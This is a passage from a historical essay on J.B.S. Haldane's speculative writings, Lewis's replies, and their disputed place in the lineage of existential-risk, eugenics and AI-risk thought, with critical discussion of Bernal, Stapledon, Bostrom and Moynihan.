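Newspapers focused more on the escape than on the deaths of those who stayed behind. In *Man's Flight from the Earth to Venus* (1927), the Christchurch *Star* reported that most of the human race would leave in a hurry, but in Haldane's story nearly everybody stays and dies. The *Press*, another Christchurch paper, compared the essay in its editorial *The Earth* (1928) with a famous passage by Arthur Balfour, in which the Sun dims and all human thoughts perish. The paper correctly noted that Haldane's catastrophe is fiery but that human purposes survive elsewhere.

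### Whose values are these?

The Venusian narrator does not much regret the end of the old human race, because "happiness does not summate". In this view, the happiness of ten million people is not a million times the happiness of ten, so another thousand million years of contented people would have achieved nothing more. But ten million people cooperating can do what none of them could do alone. The settlers have therefore bred out pity, pride and personal preferences in mating. An individual might consider his own interests fewer than a dozen times in his life.

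This argument proves less than the narrator thinks. If happiness does not add up across people, suffering presumably does not either, so torturing ten million people would be no worse than torturing ten, which few people would accept. Cooperation can certainly produce things that individuals cannot, but the results need not be good, since an army can cooperate perfectly in a massacre. The narrator also wants more planets and eventually a galaxy, and so evidently believes that some kind of value does add up.

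Not all of this was Haldane's own opinion. In the epilogue he wrote that the future would not be what people wished, and he described the Venusians as "mere components of a monstrous ant-heap". His own ideal was between their life and the pursuit of individual happiness on Earth, and he saw no reason why the world should adopt his ideal.

A page or two later, however, he came much closer to his narrator. He wrote that good actions mostly just hold off chaos, and that the average man's highest duty is to help those who create new ideas. He concluded that either humanity would prove that it was meant to last and spread without limit, and that one person's value was "negligible in comparison with that destiny", or it would perish. The words "in comparison" leave the individual some value, but not enough to protect anyone who stands in the way. Survival could not prove Haldane right, either.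 If the Venusians last for a million million years, that shows that their way of life is durable, but people could still reasonably prefer the one that ended.

### C. S. Lewis and the Devil

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made this objection in fiction. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015) says Lewis's three science-fiction novels contain "a war of worldviews" against H. G. Wells, Olaf Stapledon and Haldane. In *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), the physicist Weston tells the ruling spirit of Mars that he would kill its inhabitants to make room for humans. The spirit asks what exactly he loves. It cannot be individual people, whom he will sacrifice, or the human body and mind, since he expects his descendants to change beyond recognition, so only the line of descent is left. In 1943 Lewis told Arthur C. Clarke that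 *Possible Worlds* was one of the books that showed an outlook like Weston's was coming.

Lewis set his second novel, *Perelandra*, on a Venus that already has innocent inhabitants. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a book of lectures, he argued that humanity's power to remake itself is really the power of some people over others, especially those not yet born. This argument applies closely to Haldane's story, in which the first volunteers may leave the breeding programme, but their descendants never agreed to lose pity or to hear the community's voice in their sleep.

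Haldane replied to Lewis in 1946 in "Auld Hornie, F.R.S.", whose title joins a Scottish nickname for the Devil to the letters that Fellows of the Royal Society put after their names. A website on Lewis reprints the essay and a later attack under the title *A Scientist Strikes Back*. Haldane praised Lewis's skill and compared him to Dante and Milton, but complained that Lewis, unlike them, didn't know the science of his time. The trilogy has one decent scientist, and the villains murder him early. Haldane pointed out that very few notable scientists outside Germany and Italy had become fascists, while many more clergymen, lawyers and writers had given in to fascism.

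Haldane's "main quarrel" with Lewis was over what he called an attack on his species. Lewis, he wrote, explained human evil by the Devil and human virtue by God, and so left people to choose between alternatives that others had set, like slugs in an experimental cage. Haldane thought that people could be extremely good or bad without supernatural help, and that each generation created new possibilities of both. He was a Communist by then, and added that people who think reform hopeless end up as useful props to the rich.

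Lewis had written that a wrong sum can be put right only by going back to the error and starting again. Haldane answered with an equation from his work on mosquito breeding, 7009*x*³ − 7470*x*² − 7801*x* + 516 = 0. He guessed 0.06, put the guess into a rearranged form of the equation, got 0.0629, put that in, and finally reached 0.06261. With this method, later rounds correct a small slip. He thought that people solve moral problems in much the same way. This describes ordinary reform well, but the method can't correct a mistake that kills everybody, because nobody would be left to carry out the next round.

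Haldane never mentioned "The Last Judgment" in this review, and he did not answer the objection that a species might survive by giving up whatever made it worth saving. Lewis pressed this objection in a reply, which the editor Walter Hooper published in 1966, after both men had died. The last page or two of the manuscript are missing. Lewis wrote that he was attacking the belief that the survival of the species is the supreme goal, even if it must give up pity, happiness and freedom, and that he was not attacking scientists. His description fits Haldane's Venusians but is unfair to Haldane, who called them an ant-heap. Still, the last page of Haldane's essay shows why Lewis worried.

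In 1927 Haldane had made everything depend on humanity's destiny, but by the late 1940s his view had changed. Lewis had claimed that all human effort is hopeless in the long run unless absolute goodness governs the universe. In a second attack on Lewis, first published in the *Rationalist Annual* for 1948, Haldane replied that even if humanity died out and left nothing to any other rational beings, people could still act to make one another happy. When he reprinted both attacks in 1951, he cheerfully admitted that Lewis would be able to show that he had contradicted himself repeatedly.

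### Ten thousand years instead of forty million

Haldane returned to the subject near the end of his life in "Biological Possibilities for the Human Species in the Next Ten Thousand Years", a paper for a London symposium published in the Ciba Foundation's *Man and His Future* (1963). This time he started with nuclear war. Other peoples might decide that the white and East Asian survivors were genetically contaminated, and massacre, castrate or segregate them. Or a victor that still had half its population and a working government might conquer the rest of the world to prevent another war, then destroy most literature, art and religion. He called this second outcome "equally sinister", but added that a few centuries of Stalinism or technocracy might be a small sacrifice for uniting mankind. In the rest of the paper he assumed, as he hoped, that people would avoid both atomic war and famine.

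He now expected cloning to achieve much of what he had once expected of ectogenesis. Laboratories would clone people who had proved their ability, mostly donors aged fifty or more, and a great mathematician might spend his later years teaching his own clones. Haldane did not think that genes guaranteed success, and he suggested that clones of the poet Arthur Rimbaud might become second-rate empire builders. He also expected people to clone the wrong candidates at first. Scientists have since cloned many mammals from adult cells, beginning with Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

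Haldane thought legs were a waste of weight, food and oxygen in space travel. Gene grafting might give astronauts a gibbon's build or a monkey's grasping tail, and short legs would suit Jupiter. He even suggested that a drug like thalidomide, if it acted only on the legs, could prepare the crew of the first ship to Alpha Centauri. Thalidomide had recently caused thousands of children to be born with damaged limbs, and an embryo could not consent to being altered for a voyage. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg objected on practical grounds that surgeons could remove legs without any breeding, and that machines and changes to the growing body would alter people long before selection did. The biologist Peter Medawar complained that Haldane confused what was possible with what he found desirable, and that nobody could predict what people would want even in fifty years.

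Haldane's estimate of the speed of evolution was weaker still, because he based it on the speed of aircraft, which is irrelevant to how fast people can breed. Aeroplanes move about 300 times as fast as a person walks, so he hoped that ten thousand years of deliberate evolution might achieve as much as three million years had before. He then cut the three million years to about half a million, because populations tend to resist genetic change.

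The historian Mark Adams regards "The Last Judgment" as a credo that Haldane kept for life and that united his science, politics and popular writing. The 1963 paper supports this in that people still redesign their bodies and leave the Earth, but Haldane's values in it fit Adams's view less well. He now wanted variety and tolerance rather than the Venusians' unanimity. He hoped people would integrate their emotions and rejected a "massacre" of them. In 1927 his narrator had reported without concern that the settlers could no longer breed with new arrivals from Earth. In the Ciba Foundation volume, Haldane called splitting humanity into separate species "a terrible danger", because the species might fail to understand each other and go to war, though he allowed that later generations would be better judges of this.

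Haldane's views were still harsh. He thought that parents might one day risk a baby's life in the hope of giving it extraordinary mental powers, much as parents already urged their sons to go to war. But he was less confident than before that people would learn from catastrophe. In the discussion after the papers, he repeated his argument from *Daedalus* that applied science magnifies an evil until everybody finds it intolerable, and admitted that he had been "rather complacent about it". He said that with atomic bombs, everything was happening too quickly.

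## Do these essays belong in the ancestry of existential-risk and AI-risk thought?

Bernal read Haldane and said so in print. Stapledon almost certainly read him too, because the plot of *Last and First Men* resembles "The Last Judgment" too closely to be a likely coincidence. Haldane's link to the people who now study existential risk is weaker, and his link to fears about artificial intelligence is weaker still. Some existential-risk researchers name him as a forerunner, but this does not show that they got their ideas from him.

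### Bernal's mechanical bodies

Bernal took the idea of ectogenesis from Haldane and credited him in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He wrote that people would begin life in an ectogenetic factory, as Haldane had convincingly predicted, and then live in an ordinary body for 60 to 120 years. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder of fluid and connect it to mechanical senses and limbs, and eventually to other brains. Bernal also imagined people living in space in hollow globes about ten miles across. He called replacing the body and moving into space "obviously complementary", since someone without most of a body would need much less oxygen and food.

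Bernal's method differs from Haldane's. The volunteers in "The Last Judgment" breed for ten thousand years to fit another planet, while Bernal's people change within one lifetime and build the places they live in. Adults can also consent to surgery, which unborn children cannot do in a breeding programme. But Haldane had better evidence that his method could work, because breeders had already transformed many animals. Nobody in 1929 could keep a human brain alive outside the body, and nobody can do so for long today.

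Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening, and accepted that it would create one or more new species. He thought the mechanised people might leave the Earth to everyone else and manage it as a human zoo, without the inhabitants knowing. A newspaper article of the time, *The Man of the Future*, picked out another consequence, the end of separate individuality. Two years earlier, Haldane had imagined Venusians who had lost much of their individuality, but that likeness alone does not show that Bernal took the idea from him.

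### Stapledon's eighteen species

The philosopher Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows humanity through two billion years and eighteen species. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry on Haldane describes the novel as an extensive elaboration of the evolutionary programme in "The Last Judgment".

The plot suggests that Stapledon borrowed from Haldane. Stapledon's fifth human species discovers that the Moon is closing in on the Earth, moves to Venus, exterminates the intelligent creatures in its seas, and gives rise to new kinds of human, one of which can fly. Haldane's essay, published three years earlier, also has a falling Moon, a flight to Venus, the killing of the native life and a remade humanity. These four similarities together are hard to explain as coincidence. Stapledon's debt to Bernal is easier to prove, because he acknowledged in the preface to *Star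 Maker* (1937) that Bernal's book had suggested some of his ideas about artificial planets.

Stapledon changed what he borrowed. His emigrants alter Venus before they alter themselves, splitting ocean water to add oxygen to the air. The extermination torments them for generations, whereas Haldane's narrator passes over it in a few sentences. Stapledon's story also continues beyond Venus, with later species moving to Neptune and dying there when the Sun fails.

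Stapledon's largest addition was the Great Brains. The third human species, which is fascinated by reshaping living things, grows a brain so big that its skull is a concrete tower. This brain helps make others like it. They come to rule their makers, then kill nearly all of them and keep a few for experiments. Eventually the Great Brains realise that their minds are too narrow and design the fifth species to surpass them. The brains are living tissue, but their story is much closer to present-day fears about artificial intelligence than anything in Haldane's two essays.

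Like Haldane, Stapledon called his story a myth. He wrote in the preface that his readers had to face the possibility of their civilisation collapsing and its "spiritual treasure" being lost irrevocably. That is close to the modern idea of existential risk, although in the novel humanity recovers from one disaster after another for most of two billion years.

### Bostrom and Moynihan

In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Nick Bostrom credited *Daedalus* with setting off a chain of discussions about the future that included Russell, Bernal and Stapledon. He is plainly right about Russell and Bernal, but Stapledon drew most clearly on "The Last Judgment".

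Bostrom's summary of *Daedalus* is less reliable. He wrote that Haldane predicted a richer society with plentiful clean energy and common ectogenesis, in which genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Haldane did predict the energy and the ectogenesis, but he did not mention height. His student credits medicine rather than genetics with abolishing infectious disease, and names only better music and fewer thefts as gains from selection. The summary also makes the essay sound more cheerful than it is by omitting Haldane's statement that nobody could tell whether humanity would survive its new powers.

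The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan credits Haldane and Bernal with the "first coherent synthesis" of ideas about humanity's long-term potential, existential risk, space settlement and the redesign of human beings, which he dates to about 1930. He makes this claim in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from his book *X-Risk*.

Moynihan does not credit these essays with discovering the danger of extinction. Urbanomic's description of his book *X-Risk* traces the effort to understand such threats back more than two centuries, to the Enlightenment. His timeline also lists Vladimir Odoevsky, a Russian prince who in 1844 imagined an overcrowded humanity blowing itself up, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in the 1890s that people would have to leave the Earth to survive. In the Futures Podcast episode *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas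 Moynihan*, he dates widespread worry about self-inflicted extinction to around 1900.

So the claim depends on the word "synthesis", and even there Haldane and Bernal had a rival in H. G. Wells, whom Haldane knew well. In his 1902 lecture "The Discovery of the Future", Wells listed several ways humanity might end, including a pestilence and something from space, then predicted that our descendants would reach out among the stars. In *Daedalus* Haldane wrote that the very mention of the future suggested Wells, but he thought Wells was a generation out of date because Wells's ideas came from the physics and chemistry of his youth. Wells's lecture doesn't explain how people might deliberately remake their own biology, and this omission is the best argument for Moynihan's later date.

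Moynihan also separates extinction from religious apocalypse. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* explains that an apocalypse is a judgment with a meaning, whereas extinction would be an accident after which the universe carried on. "The Last Judgment" has a religious title, but most of its content fits the idea of extinction, since nobody judges Haldane's humans and they could have switched off the tide engines. The narrator does, however, treat their deaths as a lesson about contentment, much as a sermon would.

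### Would civilisation come back?

According to Moynihan's timeline, Haldane noted that if civilisation collapsed and people survived, there was no guarantee that an advanced civilisation would return. The timeline gives no reference, but the most likely source is "Man's Destiny", a later essay collected in *The Inequality of Man* (Haldane 1932). Haldane wrote there that civilisation was a complicated invention which had "probably been made only once", and that if it perished "it might never be made again". *Daedalus* cannot be the source, because in it Haldane expected a collapse to delay matters by only a few thousand years.

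Haldane feared a permanent return to barbarism because of a theory, fashionable at the time, that all civilisation had spread from one source, possibly Egypt. Archaeologists now think that cities and states arose separately in several parts of the world, including Mesopotamia, China, Mexico and Peru, which makes a permanent return less likely than he feared. His argument works better for industry based on science, which did begin only once and had plenty of easily mined coal at the start.

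Haldane then estimated the danger from war. He wrote that if weapons improved as much in the next century as in the last, a world war followed by revolutions would probably destroy civilisation everywhere. But he could see no way to pack much more energy into a shell, and chemists had found nothing much more poisonous than mustard gas in forty-one years. He therefore put the odds slightly against such an end, "unless atomic energy can be tapped, which is wildly unlikely". By his reasoning, the odds should have turned against civilisation once the United States dropped two atomic bombs, thirteen years after the book came out.

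After the war Haldane took the bomb seriously, though mainly for its genetic effects. Time quoted him as saying that bombs could kill a tenth of humanity without destroying civilisation, but that mutations causing abnormalities in a tenth of the population "may very easily destroy it". Long-term studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear increase in inherited defects, so he probably overrated this danger compared with the blast, fire and famine of a large nuclear war.

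### Extinction and eugenics

In "Man's Destiny", Haldane worried more about the suppression of research than about war. He thought it as likely as not that religion, politics or public opinion would strangle research before people learned to control their own evolution. Evolution would then continue as usual, which he thought mostly meant decline. He noted that the ancestors of barnacles had heads, and that people might lose their intelligence just as easily. After a golden age of peace, genius would become rarer and bodies weaker, and in a few thousand or a few hundred thousand years humanity would return to barbarism and die out. He hoped that people would at least spare the rat, which he thought had as good a chance as any animal of evolving intelligence next.

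Haldane attributed this decline to what eugenicists had long feared. His account of extinction in this essay is also a eugenic argument: he wrote that if the less intelligent went on having more children than the able, humanity would probably "go the way of the dodo and the kiwi".

That supports the main criticism of Moynihan's history. Tyler Harper, who teaches environmental studies, reports in *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), his review of *X-Risk*, that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. He complains that Moynihan describes Haldane's eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Moynihan also presents ectogenesis as an anticipation of the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone, without saying that Haldane meant it as a tool of selection. Moynihan's timeline lists "bioenhancement" among Haldane's themes but never mentions eugenics. Bostrom's history does discuss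 eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of some 64,000 Americans and the support it had from left-wing progressives, but does not connect Haldane with it.

Harper shows that many of Haldane's contemporaries shared his interest in eugenics. Fisher wrote in 1926 about eugenics as a cure for the decay of civilisations, and Julian Huxley warned in a 1936 lecture that without it humanity would "gradually destroy itself". Harper mistakenly quotes the student's remark in *Daedalus* about the "less desirable" as Haldane's own, but the error matters little because Haldane held much the same view.

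The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Haldane soon came to disapprove of eugenics, and cites his *Heredity and Politics* (1938). He did turn against the movement's claims and methods, but in 1963 he still proposed cloning gifted people.

None of this shows that worrying about extinction is a mistake, since an asteroid is equally dangerous whoever warns about it. The history matters more for the other half of the definition of existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because someone has to decide what that potential is. Haldane measured it largely by intelligence and achievement, and he believed it was already declining because the wrong people were having children.

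Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the field, thinks the problem continues today. Torres and SJ Beard, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, divide the field's short history into three waves: one openly transhumanist, one shaped by longtermism, and a more recent one that draws on disaster studies and environmental science. On this account, Haldane has most in common with the earliest wave. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, still hope for a utopia that only a controllable superintelligence could bring. Torres argues that this utopia would itself almost certainly end our species.

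"The Last Judgment" raises this problem clearly. Its Venusians can no longer have children with people from Earth and have bred out pity. Haldane saw them as humanity's escape, but a reader who cares about people as they are now could reasonably conclude that they had replaced humanity. This likeness does not show that Yudkowsky and Soares inherited anything from Haldane. Torres would need evidence of what they read or whom they learned from.

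Bell and Taillandier focus on politics rather than eugenics, placing Haldane in a socialist transhumanism between the wars and describing how the movement later became liberal. Bernal fits this account because, according to Verso Books, he wrote his book before and while he was becoming a Marxist. Haldane does too. In *The Inequality of Man*, as in 1924, he used the eugenicists' claims about the poor to argue for social reform, but he now added that he did not regard those claims as proven.

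Later transhumanists' politics differ from Haldane's, which affects what they could have inherited from him. In *Daedalus*, society chooses the parents of the next generation, perhaps by a vote. Bostrom stresses individual liberty and thinks transhumanism has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche. Someone who wants to let people alter themselves can admire Haldane's ambition but reject the collective selection of parents.

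### Haldane and longtermism

"Man's Destiny" is the closest Haldane came to longtermism. He called the 600 million years since our ancestors were worms negligible beside humanity's possible future. He saw no limit to human progress if people took charge of their own evolution. Within a million years the average person might think like Newton and compose like Bach, and people might settle planets around other stars. Whether any of it happened would depend "very largely on the events of the next few centuries".

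Many longtermists also believe the present is unusually important, but for nearly the opposite reason. In 1932, Haldane worried more about people having too little science than too much. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures appear in Hear This Idea's summary, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He puts the chance from natural causes at only one in 10,000 and attributes nearly all the remaining risk to human activity, above all to engineered diseases and AI.

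"The Last Judgment" also differs from a common longtermist argument over why the future matters. In that argument, the value of a future is the number of people in it multiplied by the worth of each life, so if lives are equally good, a thousand times as many people makes the future a thousand times as good. Extinction is therefore far worse than a disaster that kills most people but lets the rest recover. Haldane's narrator denies that happiness adds up across people, and wants humanity to last because of what it can achieve.

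In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. It combines three beliefs: that a technologically mature future could hold enormous utilitarian value, that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent this, even by exceptional means. The narrator shares the last two beliefs but not the utilitarian part of the first. But not every longtermist relies on adding up happiness, and some also value achievement.

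The moral argument also predates Haldane. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that letting humanity die out would be the greatest of conceivable crimes by utilitarian standards. Haldane was less clear about duty. In "Man's Destiny" he wrote that the welfare of remote descendants might require a heavy sacrifice of present happiness and liberty, and that "it does not follow that such a sacrifice will be made", but he did not say whether people would be wrong to refuse.

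### Butler's machines

*Daedalus* expresses a fear of machines only on its opening pages. Haldane described men in battle who looked like servants of the explosions, and added that a battle three years later would have shown them running in terror from "gigantic steel slugs", meaning tanks. He then asked whether the novelist Samuel Butler had been right. Butler had suggested in the 1860s and 1870s that machines evolve much as animals do. He argued that machines cannot breed by themselves, but people help them reproduce by building them, as bees help clover. In Haldane's summary, machines take over one of man's activities after another and "end by ousting him from the mastery of this planet".

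Haldane called this vision even more horrible than science destroying humanity, and said that a survey of current research might help to assess it. The survey covers lighting, windmills, drugs, embryos and synthetic food, but he never returns to the question. He probably lost interest because he thought the most important discoveries would now come from biology. The dangers he listed in "Man's Destiny" do not include machines either.

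Haldane did write about thinking machines in 1952, in a short note, "The Mechanical Chess-Player", in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Earlier that year, W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, had asked in the same journal whether a chess machine could outplay its designer. Ashby thought it could if it tried random variations and kept those that worked, as natural selection does. His question bears on whether a machine can surpass its makers, but whether it would oust them is a very different question.

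The statistician I. J. Good made the modern argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machines, like Butler's, produce their own successors, but Good's argument depends on their intelligence, which Haldane's summary of Butler doesn't mention. Moynihan's timeline gives Good a separate entry and does not link him to Haldane. Bostrom's history also discusses the two separately, placing Good after the mathematician John von Neumann, who had talked in the 1950s about technology approaching a point beyond which human life could not continue as before.

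The best-documented connection between Haldane and AI risk is therefore Bostrom. He had named *Daedalus* as a landmark by 2005, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, one of the most influential books on the dangers of AI. But he had already defined existential risk in 2002, and he praised *Daedalus* for its hope of improving people without mentioning its page about machines.
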